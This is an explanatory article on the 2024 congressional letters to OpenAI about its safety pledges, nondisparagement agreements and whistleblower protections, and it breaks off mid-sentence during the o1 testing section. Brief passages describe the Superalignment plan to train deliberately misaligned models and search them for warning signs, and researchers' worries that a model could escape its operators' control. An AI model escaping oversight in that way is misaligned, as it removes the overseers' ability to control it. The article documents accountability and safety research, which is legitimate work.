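# The 2024 congressional letters to OpenAI on safety commitments, nondisparagement agreements and whistleblowers

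## What led members of Congress to write to OpenAI

In July and August 2024, members of the US Congress sent three letters to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The members asked whether OpenAI would keep a promise about safety research, whether employees could criticise the company without losing money they had already earned, and how someone inside the company could report a danger. The senators who wrote the first letter, on 22 July, relied mainly on news reports from the previous ten weeks. Those reports covered a year in which OpenAI made large public commitments on safety and then lost both leaders of the team responsible for the most ambitious one.

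OpenAI, a San Francisco company, started as a nonprofit research laboratory and became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. During the period the letters cover, it ran a fast-growing commercial business under a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive.

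### The promises of July 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, a new research group led by cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Developers at the time relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This method works only while the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected people to lose that ability once AI systems became much smarter than humans, which they thought could happen within the decade. They admitted that OpenAI had no solution.

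The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and to run it at very large scale. To trust such a system, they would first need a way to train it on tasks that people cannot easily grade, using other AI systems to help with the grading. They would then search the trained model for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their tools caught them. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team worked on future systems, while other groups at OpenAI worked on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so the team's later disbanding did not end all safety work at the company.

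Sixteen days after that announcement, on 21 July, President Biden brought seven companies to Washington to announce a set of voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight commitments, under three headings:

- **Safety.** The companies would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and would share information about risks with one another and with governments.
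- **Security.** They would guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, and that a thief would need in order to run a copy of the model) against outsiders and insiders alike. They would also encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.
- **Trust.** They would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

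The full text, which OpenAI published on its site, is more modest than the list suggests. Commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks a commitment and does not provide for anyone to check compliance. It also does not fix any amount of computing power for safety research or address employees' freedom to speak, the two subjects that later caused OpenAI the most trouble. OpenAI (2023) reported its progress on the commitments in October 2023, ahead of a British government summit on AI safety, and the senators later cited that report.

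### The departures of May 2024

In November 2023 the nonprofit board fired Altman and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as board chairman. Altman returned to his post. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that the safety of what OpenAI was building was still disputed and that Sutskever was rarely seen.

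At least seven safety researchers left OpenAI between November and mid-May, according to *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by the news site Vox. They included William Saunders, who left in February, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April. Another was Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. Aschenbrenner later gave a different explanation in a podcast interview, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in June in *OpenAI #8*. He said he wrote a memo about weak protection against espionage, shared it with the board after a serious security incident, and received a formal warning for doing so. He said the company then told him it would not have fired him without the memo. OpenAI had not responded to his account when Mowshowitz wrote, more than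 a week after the interview.

On Tuesday 14 May Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned", Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever made no complaint in his farewell and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May, the day after his last day at work. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put more effort into preparing for the next generation of models, according to the Milwaukee Independent. Lawfare picked out his statement that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed for its research. He also wrote that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

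Leike had run the team and knew firsthand what it received, so his complaint about computing power carries more weight than an outsider's would, but he gave no figure. Four days later, Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised.

By then the team no longer existed. Bloomberg reported on 17 May that OpenAI had dissolved it and would fold its work into the company's broader research, less than eleven months into a project meant to take four years. The commentary in Lawfare took this as a sign that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Reassigning researchers does not prove that, but the company had now lost the two people whose names were on the original promise. In late May OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, announcing at the same time that it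 had begun training its next frontier model. VentureBeat noted that many of the committee's members already sat on the board.

### Exit agreements and vested equity

Also on 17 May, Vox reported on the papers that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The dispute that followed concerned two kinds of contract term that journalists often treated as one.

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, protects confidential information. An engineer bound by one may not reveal how her employer trained an unreleased model, even to praise it, but she may call the company reckless as long as she reveals nothing confidential. Most technology companies use NDAs, and few people object to them in principle, since businesses have real secrets to keep.

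A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticism, whether or not the critic reveals a secret. An engineer bound by one could not call the company reckless, even if every fact she relied on had already appeared in a newspaper. This harms public debate about safety more than a nondisclosure agreement does, because the people who know most can share only favourable opinions. According to the Vox passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI's exit papers contained both nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms, and the ban on criticism was to last for life.

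The papers' force came from equity, a share in the company's value. Business Insider explained that new technology companies commonly pay lower starting salaries and make up the difference with equity that could be worth millions if the company succeeds. Employees earn this equity in instalments by staying, and the part they have earned is "vested". OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so an employee whose vested equity is worth a lot may still depend on the company for a chance to sell it, usually in a "tender offer", an organised sale in which holders can exchange equity for cash.

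Whether the equity had already vested matters for judging what OpenAI did. By Aschenbrenner's account, he lost his job just before a first block of equity worth close to a million dollars would have vested, and the company offered him that equity, which he did not yet own, if he signed the exit papers. He refused. Kokotajlo understood from his papers that he would forfeit equity that had already vested unless he signed, and he refused as well. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which carried the opening of Vox's second story, described the choice as one between silence and money that people "had already earned".

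### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and others then made a general demand that went beyond their own cases. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Seven signed by name: former OpenAI employees Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler; Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, four as current OpenAI employees and two as former ones. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

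Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI, and nobody working there at the time signed by name. Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the current employees feared retaliation. Thirteen people are a small share of these companies' present and past staff, too few to show much about how common their worries were. Nanda wrote that he had nothing of his own to warn about and signed because he wanted every leading laboratory, not only OpenAI, held to a higher standard.

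The signatories argued from a gap in knowledge. AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems that nobody outside can see, have only weak duties to tell governments about it, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise them properly, employees are among the few people able to hold them to account. The signatories therefore asked the companies to commit to four principles:

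1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may raise such concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
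4. It will not retaliate against people who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed.

They made these requests of companies because they did not expect the law to help. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Unlike an accountant reporting fraud, a researcher who believes that a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control may have no violation of the law to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for a new federal statute, describes the same gap two years later. The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal act that protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees. In the private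 sector, protection depends on the kind of wrongdoing reported, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports that a law has been broken.

The letter's first request concerned nondisparagement agreements, and its fourth, the one that drew criticism, concerned NDAs. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, agreed that a field with such risks needs some form of whistleblower protection. But he thought the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous, and would damage the trust that had so far allowed them to talk freely about catastrophic risk in public. He thought a narrower request, limited to discussing risk without confidential material, would have been enough.

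The signatories had partly anticipated Achiam's objection. They agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. No such process existed in June 2024, so Achiam's reading of the request was roughly right at the time. The letter also does not specify who decides that a process has failed, and in practice that would often be the employee. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signatories, thought the first three requests should be uncontroversial but the fourth was "not obviously a good idea". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, welcomed "rigorous debate" in a general statement that did not address any of the four requests.

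### What the senators had read

On 4 July, The New York Times reported on a hack at OpenAI. On 12 July, The Washington Post reported that the company had rushed safety testing of its new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. The next day, the Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's employment agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets.

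Congress had no AI safety statute to apply to any of this. A bipartisan group of senators led by Charles Schumer had published recommendations earlier in the year, but a comprehensive law in 2024 was looking less likely as the election approached, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024), a reprint of the Post's coverage. The government still relied largely on voluntary commitments that the companies had made at the White House, and the Post's story about GPT-4o suggested that OpenAI had undercut its commitment within a year.

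The footnotes to the U.S. Senate letter (2024) of 22 July show what its five signatories had in front of them. They cited eight press articles:

| Date | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Vox | Why safety staff were leaving OpenAI |
| 21 May 2024 | Fortune | The unmet promise of computing power |
| May 2024 | Vox | Leaked exit documents and vested equity |
| 4 June 2024 | The New York Times | The insiders behind the Right to Warn letter |
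| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times | The hack at OpenAI |
| 12 July 2024 | The Washington Post | Safety testing of GPT-4o |
| 13 July 2024 | The Washington Post | The whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC |
| Undated in the footnote | Politico's European edition | Government testing of AI models |

They also cited the White House fact sheet and three OpenAI publications: the Superalignment announcement, the October 2023 progress report, and a code of conduct requiring its suppliers to give whistleblowers a safe way to report. They did not cite the Right to Warn letter itself, though they knew of it at least through The New York Times.

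The evidence was stronger for some concerns than for others. OpenAI had made its promises publicly, and Vox had published exit documents. But the claims about computing power came from Fortune's unnamed sources, and only OpenAI had the figures that could confirm or refute them. The senators therefore wrote that the reports "raise questions", and gave Altman until 13 August to answer.

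## What the three letters asked and what power stood behind them

Before the five senators' deadline arrived, Altman received two more letters from Congress. The first came from Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblowing. Warren and Trahan (2024), Massachusetts Democrats from the Senate and the House, sent the second a week later.

| Date (2024) | Signatories | Party | Answers due | Questions |
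|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King | Four Democrats; King is an independent who sits with them | 13 August | 12 |
| 1 August | Senator Charles Grassley | Republican | 15 August | 3 |
| 8 August | Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan | Democrats | 22 August | 5, in 19 lettered parts |

All three letters concern what OpenAI's staff may say and to whom, but the lawmakers asked for different things. The five senators mostly asked for assurances, while Grassley asked for documents. Warren and Trahan wrote after OpenAI had replied to the five senators, and asked probing questions about that reply.

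### The five senators' request for assurances

The five senators cited national security as one reason for writing. OpenAI was by then working with American security and defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, so weaknesses inside the company could affect the government too.

In Question 1 of the U.S. Senate letter, the senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its public commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, the actual percentage.

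In 2023, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the compute it had already secured to the Superalignment team's research. The senators' paraphrase has no cut-off date and covers AI safety research of every kind. It is stricter than the pledge if OpenAI's compute has grown quickly, because a fifth of the current total would be far more than a fifth of the 2023 total. But it is also looser, because OpenAI could count safety work that had nothing to do with the Superalignment team. These differences gave OpenAI room to choose which version to answer.

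Four questions dealt with employees. In question 2, the senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements against current and former staff. The wording is narrow because a company can promise not to enforce a clause but leave it in the signed contract, where a former employee who never hears of the promise will keep obeying it. The wording also leaves out agreements with a fixed term, such as five years.

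In Question 3, the senators asked whether OpenAI would also remove any other terms it could use to penalise employees who publicly raised concerns, such as the power to stop someone from selling equity in a tender offer. Former employees shut out of these sales might keep every share and still have no way to turn them into cash, so a company with that power has little need to threaten to cancel their shares. If OpenAI would not give up the power, the senators wanted it to explain why and to describe what stopped it from using the power against whistleblowers.

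Questions 4 and 6 were about internal reporting. The senators asked whether employees had a procedure for raising cybersecurity and safety concerns, how the company handled those concerns, and whether staff had complained about its cybersecurity. Citing OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers, they also asked whether OpenAI itself banned retaliation and gave whistleblowers a channel, and to whom its channels reported. The last point matters because a complaint about a management decision is worth little if it goes only to the managers who made it.

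Three more questions covered testing before release. The senators asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems, and whether the company planned to give them a role in its governance, for instance on the new Safety and Security Committee. Question 9 asked whether OpenAI would commit to making its next foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other products can run) available to US government agencies for testing, review, analysis and assessment before deployment. The senators did not ask whether OpenAI would wait for the results or change anything in response.

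The remaining questions were on security and on what happens after release:

- Question 5 asked how OpenAI protected its models and research from theft by criminals or foreign adversaries.
- Question 10 asked what misuse the company had observed in its latest models, and how large a risk had to become before its monitoring was highly likely to catch it.
- Question 11 asked whether it would publish assessments of the effects of models already in use.
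- Question 12 asked for documentation of how it planned to meet its White House commitments.

The senators asked for documents only in the last of their twelve questions. OpenAI could answer nearly all the others with a yes or its own description, and the senators could not independently check either. In the Washington Post story that ITPro Today reprinted, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, immediately called the requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on employees and asked what OpenAI was doing to change the message its staff had absorbed. He thought Congress should investigate and hold hearings.

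### Grassley's request for documents

Grassley began his inquiry before he wrote his letter. His staff spoke with OpenAI's staff on 19 July, three days before the five senators wrote, and again on 29 July, and requested records. He mentioned both conversations in the letter and then asked in writing, which suggests he did not yet have what he wanted.

While the five senators had asked mainly about employees who speak in public, Grassley worried that OpenAI's agreements were stopping employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators, meaning reports that the law forbids an employer to punish. A nondisclosure agreement can do more harm here than a ban on criticism, because a useful report to a regulator usually contains confidential facts. Grassley drew on the Post's articles and on a letter he had obtained in which OpenAI whistleblowers described their complaint to the Securities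 and Exchange Commission (SEC). He also cited the Right to Warn letter directly.

He made three requests. First, he asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, nondisparagement and nondisclosure agreements and, if so, for copies of the new versions. A lawyer on his staff could then read the copies, rather than rely on the company's account of them, to check whether they protected reports to regulators.

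In his second request, Grassley asked how many times employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities between 2023 and the date of the letter. For each case he wanted all the records, including which authority was involved, what the information was about and whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosure. The request followed from the whistleblowers' allegation that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent first. Any number above zero would have supported the allegation, and a record of refusals would have been very damaging. Zero would have been harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody had anything to report, that people had gone to an agency without asking, or that they had thought it too risky to ask.

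Finally, Grassley asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, with the basis and outcome of each. He wrote a day after OpenAI replied to the five senators, and he did not mention that reply.

### Warren and Trahan's cross-examination

Warren and Trahan repeatedly cited that reply, along with both earlier letters, and wrote that they wanted to learn "whether federal intervention may be necessary". They shared their letter exclusively with The Verge, which first reported it in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

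They made one argument that the earlier letters lacked. As far as they could tell, OpenAI employees had raised safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. Leike's posts, for example, came four days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o. A warning that late cannot affect the release, so one reason to protect whistleblowers is to get them to speak sooner. The letter's background section wrongly dates the Right to Warn letter, published on 4 June, to "last month".

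Warren and Trahan asked for the evidence behind each of OpenAI's statements. OpenAI had told the five senators that it set up an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024. Warren and Trahan asked how employees had learned of it, how many reports it had received, how many of those had reached the board, what came of them, and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it, formally or informally. The counts would have shown whether people trusted the hotline enough to use it. OpenAI may have been unable to answer the question about penalties in full, because it would not have known who made the anonymous reports.

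OpenAI had also said that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked for the current handbook and every version used since January 2022. They also asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employee's signed agreements conflicted. The answer mattered because a handbook that permits a report to the SEC gives little protection if a severance contract forbids the same report and the contract prevails.

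On nondisparagement, Warren and Trahan asked for the updated documents and for copies of the May and July 2024 messages in which OpenAI said it had told staff of the changes. These requests resemble Grassley's, but Warren and Trahan wanted to see what employees had been able to read as well as the new contracts.

The longest group of questions concerned safety review before release. Warren and Trahan recalled that in 2022 Microsoft ran the unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this and later admitted it. The lawmakers asked for an account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, the circumstances in which the company would allow this, and a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked how capable a model had to be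 to require review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI had described in its reply.

They also followed up on OpenAI's commitment to government testing. OpenAI had written that it was moving towards an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, early access to its next model. They asked whether the agreement would let the institute delay or halt a release, which the five senators had not asked in question 9. The answer would show whether the government could stop a release under the agreement or only examine the model.

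The last group dealt with Altman's personal investments, which neither of the earlier letters had raised. Drawing largely on The Wall Street Journal, Warren and Trahan wrote that these were worth at least $2.8 billion and included a growing number of start-ups that did business with OpenAI. Their first example was Reddit, of which Altman controlled 7.6 percent. When OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's share price rose 10.5 percent and his stake gained $69 million. Their second example was RainAI, a chip developer in which he had invested more than $1 million. OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips.

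Warren and Trahan argued that being on both sides of these deals might strengthen Altman's incentive to release products quickly, regardless of safety. Their examples show that he could profit personally from OpenAI's choice of partners, which is an ordinary conflict of interest, but not that he hurried a release. His gain from the Reddit deal did not depend on when the next model came out. Their questions were more cautious than their argument. They asked for the conflicts policy that OpenAI had reportedly adopted after Altman's return, a list of the audit committee's investigations into his conflicts and their outcomes, and the specific protections in place. They also asked whether anyone had required him to sell an investment or stay out of a decision.

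### What a letter can compel

Altman could have ignored all three letters without breaking the law. Members of Congress may ask a private company for anything, but the company must comply only if it receives a subpoena, a formal order to produce documents or testify. According to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, ranking members (the most senior minority-party member of each committee) and individual members other than chairs may seek voluntary cooperation but have no authority to open an official committee investigation or issue a subpoena.

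None of the signatories claimed more than that. The five senators each signed as "United States Senator" and did not invoke a committee, although the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) described him the next day as a senior member of the Commerce Committee. Warren signed as a senator and Trahan as a member of Congress. Only Grassley signed with a committee title, as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, and he listed a member of his committee staff as the contact. Rapallo (2026) explains in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that a ranking member can use the minority's committee staff and funds to conduct inquiries. Grassley therefore had staff who could investigate, but his title gave him no power to compel an answer.

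He would have needed the other party's support to get a subpoena. Senate committees generally issue one when the chair and the ranking member agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. *The Power to Investigate*, the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide to the Congress then sitting, adds that Democratic chairs could also issue subpoenas by a majority vote of their committees. The Budget Committee had recently issued its first subpoena in decades, with support from both parties, so one was possible in principle. But a committee may investigate only within its jurisdiction, and OpenAI's employment contracts have little to do with the federal budget. A Commerce Committee inquiry would have been a more natural fit.

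A subpoena also takes time to enforce. Once a committee has authorised it and the chair has signed and served it, the recipient must legally comply. If the recipient refuses, the full House or Senate can vote to refer the matter for criminal prosecution, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia then takes it to a grand jury. Either chamber can instead authorise a civil suit. Both chambers once arrested people who defied them and detained them until they complied, but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) finds no sign that either has done so since the 1930s. Contempt votes are also rare. Rapallo counts 23 on the floor of the House or Senate between 1980 and 2022.

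In practice, Congress gets most of its information without compelling anyone to provide it. Companies regularly answer questions about their activities, and Rapallo gives the example of a two-year drug pricing investigation in which a House committee gathered 1.5 million pages of nonpublic documents without a subpoena. But those companies knew the committee could turn to subpoenas if they refused. OpenAI faced no such committee inquiry, so the letters put less pressure on it.

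The members could still apply political pressure. They published the letters and could draw attention to a poor answer or to silence. They could also write laws. Warren and Trahan openly tied their questions to the need for federal intervention and listed whistleblower bills they had already introduced. This gave a company that wanted good relations with Washington a reason to reply, but a weaker reason to hand over embarrassing records, since OpenAI could satisfy much of the pressure with a courteous letter.

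### When a false answer is a crime

A company that answers Congress voluntarily can still commit a crime by lying. The main law is section 1001 of Title 18 of the United States Code, and the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out its elements. Unlike perjury, the offence does not require an oath. It covers written answers, and it applies to companies as well as individuals. A prosecutor must prove that the statement was false, that the speaker knew this or chose not to know it and meant to deceive, and that the statement was material, meaning it could influence the body that received it. An individual faces up to five years in prison. Fines can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more.

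It is unclear whether the law covers replies to letters like these. After a 1995 Supreme Court decision upset the earlier understanding of section 1001, Congress partly restored the section's application to the legislative branch. Under the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*, a false statement to Congress is an offence under the section in two situations. The first is an administrative matter, such as a claim for payment or a document that must be submitted by law. The second is an "investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, consistent with the rules of the House or Senate.

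OpenAI's replies were not administrative, so only the second category could apply. The letters from the five senators and from Warren and Trahan fit it badly, because they named no committee and announced no investigation. Grassley's letter is a closer case. He wrote under a committee title, used committee staff and described his purpose as congressional oversight. Yet the rules do not allow a ranking member to open an official investigation, so a defence lawyer could argue that the Budget Committee had authorised nothing. A prosecutor might answer that a senator's office is itself an "office of the Congress". The statute does not define that phrase clearly enough to settle the point, but on the more natural reading a false reply to any of the three letters would probably have fallen outside the section.

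The law on obstructing Congress leaves similar doubt. It protects inquiries by either chamber or a committee. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the law did not cover the Office of Congressional Ethics, which looks into complaints about House members. Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020) points out that the court did not directly address inquiries by individual members.

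The same court upheld the false-statement convictions of the congressional aide in that case because he had certified that his response to the ethics office was complete. Leaving something out is not normally a crime under section 1001 unless the person had a legal duty to disclose it, but certifying an incomplete response as complete is a false statement. None of the three letters asked OpenAI for such a certificate, so even if section 1001 applied, the company could have skipped a question, or answered an easier version of it, without committing the offence. A prosecutor also could not build a case on the answer to a fundamentally ambiguous question, which would have been a problem for anyone relying on the senators' loose wording of the 20 percent pledge. If OpenAI made a promise and later broke it, that would not by itself prove that the company had lied when it made the promise.

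Congress could not have brought a case itself. It can refer a suspected false statement to the Justice Department, but only the executive branch can decide whether to prosecute, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

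## Whether OpenAI's reply answered the senators

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the five senators on 31 July 2024, nine days after they wrote and almost two weeks before their deadline. He addressed most of the subjects they had raised, but on several he answered a question close to, but not the same as, the one they had asked.

The comparison below relies on three secondhand accounts of his letter and one figure from The Washington Post. Warren and Trahan quoted the letter with page numbers, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* summarised it, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety promises, reproduced passages in a critical comment a few days later.

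### The case for the reply

Kwon mostly pointed to things OpenAI had already done. It had voided the nondisparagement terms for current and former employees in May, two months before the senators asked about them, and had followed up in July with a second message and revised documents. It had set up its anonymous hotline in March, before Sutskever and Leike resigned. It had consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o's risks, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald.

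OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee was reviewing its processes and policies, and a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. The company was also "moving towards an agreement" to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, and Altman confirmed the talks on X.

OpenAI had started to make this case in public before Kwon wrote. After the senators sent their letter, The Decoder noted several company statements on X that it thought might be a response. They covered the committee, the revision of OpenAI's employment contracts and its Preparedness Framework (the rules it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release).

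A company can also have fair reasons to say less than a senator asks. Explaining in detail how OpenAI protected its models would have helped anyone planning to steal them. Describing employees' complaints about cybersecurity might have exposed both a weakness and the person who reported it. OpenAI had not yet signed anything with the institute, so "moving towards" was accurate, and a firm commitment would have promised terms that the two sides were still negotiating. The senators had mainly asked for assurances, and they received most of them early.

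### The case against it

Stein-Perlman thought the reply ignored all the important questions and instead boasted about loosely related safety work. He considered questions 3, 4a and 9 the most important, and possibly question 6, on retaliation, though he said he did not know the facts on that one.

In question 3, the senators asked about penalties such as exclusion from tender offers. OpenAI replied that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, which the senators had not asked about.

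Question 4a was whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity. A "yes" would have revealed little, because by then the public already knew of one such case from Aschenbrenner's account of his memo to the board, which a "no" would have contradicted. But a "yes" would also have invited the senators to ask what happened to the person who complained. Of Stein-Perlman's three examples, this is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI could have confirmed that complaints existed without describing them.

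He was less fair about question 9, on government testing, since Kwon did address the subject. But the senators had asked for a commitment, and Kwon only described negotiations towards an agreement that OpenAI could still abandon.

The table sets the senators' questions beside the answers that Warren and Trahan, Bloomberg, Stein-Perlman and the Post quoted or described.

| Question | What the senators asked | What OpenAI answered | What those passages leave open |
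|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will OpenAI honour its 20 percent pledge, and how? | It continues to uphold the pledge, which covers safety work across the company over several years | How much compute it had provided so far |
| 2 | Will it refrain from enforcing permanent nondisparagement agreements? | Yes, except in specific cases where the agreement is mutual | How many people the exception covers |
| 3 | Will it remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It will not cancel vested equity | Whether it can still exclude critics from tender offers |
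| 4 | Can employees raise safety and cybersecurity concerns, and have they raised any about cybersecurity? | They can use an anonymous hotline and other channels | Whether anyone had complained about cybersecurity |
| 6 | Does it ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a channel? | The employee handbook bans retaliation and allows reports to any government agency | Whether the handbook prevails over a signed agreement |
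| 7 | Can independent experts test its systems before release? | More than 100 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks | How long they had, and whether they could affect the release |
| 8 | Will independent experts have a role in testing and governance? | A new Safety and Security Committee is reviewing its processes | Whether outside experts would join the committee |
| 9 | Will it commit to government testing of its next foundation model? | It is moving towards an agreement on early access | Whether it would sign, and on what terms |

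None of these accounts quotes an answer to question 5, 10, 11 or 12, which covered theft, misuse after release, published impact assessments and the White House commitments. Kwon may have addressed them in passages that nobody quoted, so Stein-Perlman's charge is easier to judge on the three questions he named than on the whole reply. He was right about two of those and partly right about the third.

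### How fast OpenAI tested GPT-4o

The figure of 100 experts was relevant to the most specific accusation against OpenAI, the Post's report that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. The tests took a week and were meant to stop the model from causing catastrophic harm. As Grassley noted in his letter, OpenAI defined "catastrophic" as incidents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severely harm or kill many people.

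Accounts differ on who admitted that the safety work was "squeezed". Grassley wrote that the Post had quoted multiple employees saying that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols, but the Post's own story about his letter attributed "squeezed" to an OpenAI representative. If the Post is right, the one-week timetable came from the company itself and was never really in dispute. Warren and Trahan also quoted a former employee who had told the Post that the safety work was "rushed and not very solid".

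OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said of the timetable, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process," but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff.

She and the critics could both be right. A team working long hours can run every planned test in a week and still have too little time to repeat a test, follow up an odd result or fix what it finds. Cutting corners would mean dropping tests or disregarding results, and a short timetable does not show that anyone did either. The number of outside experts does not rule that out, because a hundred people can each look at a model briefly, and the complaint was about the work of OpenAI's own safety team.

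OpenAI would have had to show which tests it had planned, which it ran, and what it did with the results to settle the matter. Warren and Trahan came close to requesting this when they asked about bypassed safety protocols and whether OpenAI had changed its review since the complaints about GPT-4o. The talks with the AI Safety Institute mattered because an outside tester with its own access to a model would not have to rely on the company's account.

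### Early access for the government

On 29 August 2024, four weeks after Kwon's reply, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the AI Safety Institute, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. It would do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

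This went beyond question 9, which concerned only the next model. But Warren and Trahan had asked whether the institute could delay or halt a release, and NIST announced no such power. The institute could examine a model and give advice, but OpenAI would decide whether to release it.

The arrangement soon led to a test of OpenAI's o1. The American and British institutes examined the model for a limited period and gave the company their findings before its release on 5 December 2024. The UK AI Security Institute lists this exercise next to a similar one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December, thirteen days after the model's release.

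The testers looked at cyberattack skills, biology, and software and AI development. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and other federal agencies helped the American team. In each area they compared o1 with models already in use, including GPT-4o, to see whether it could do anything new:

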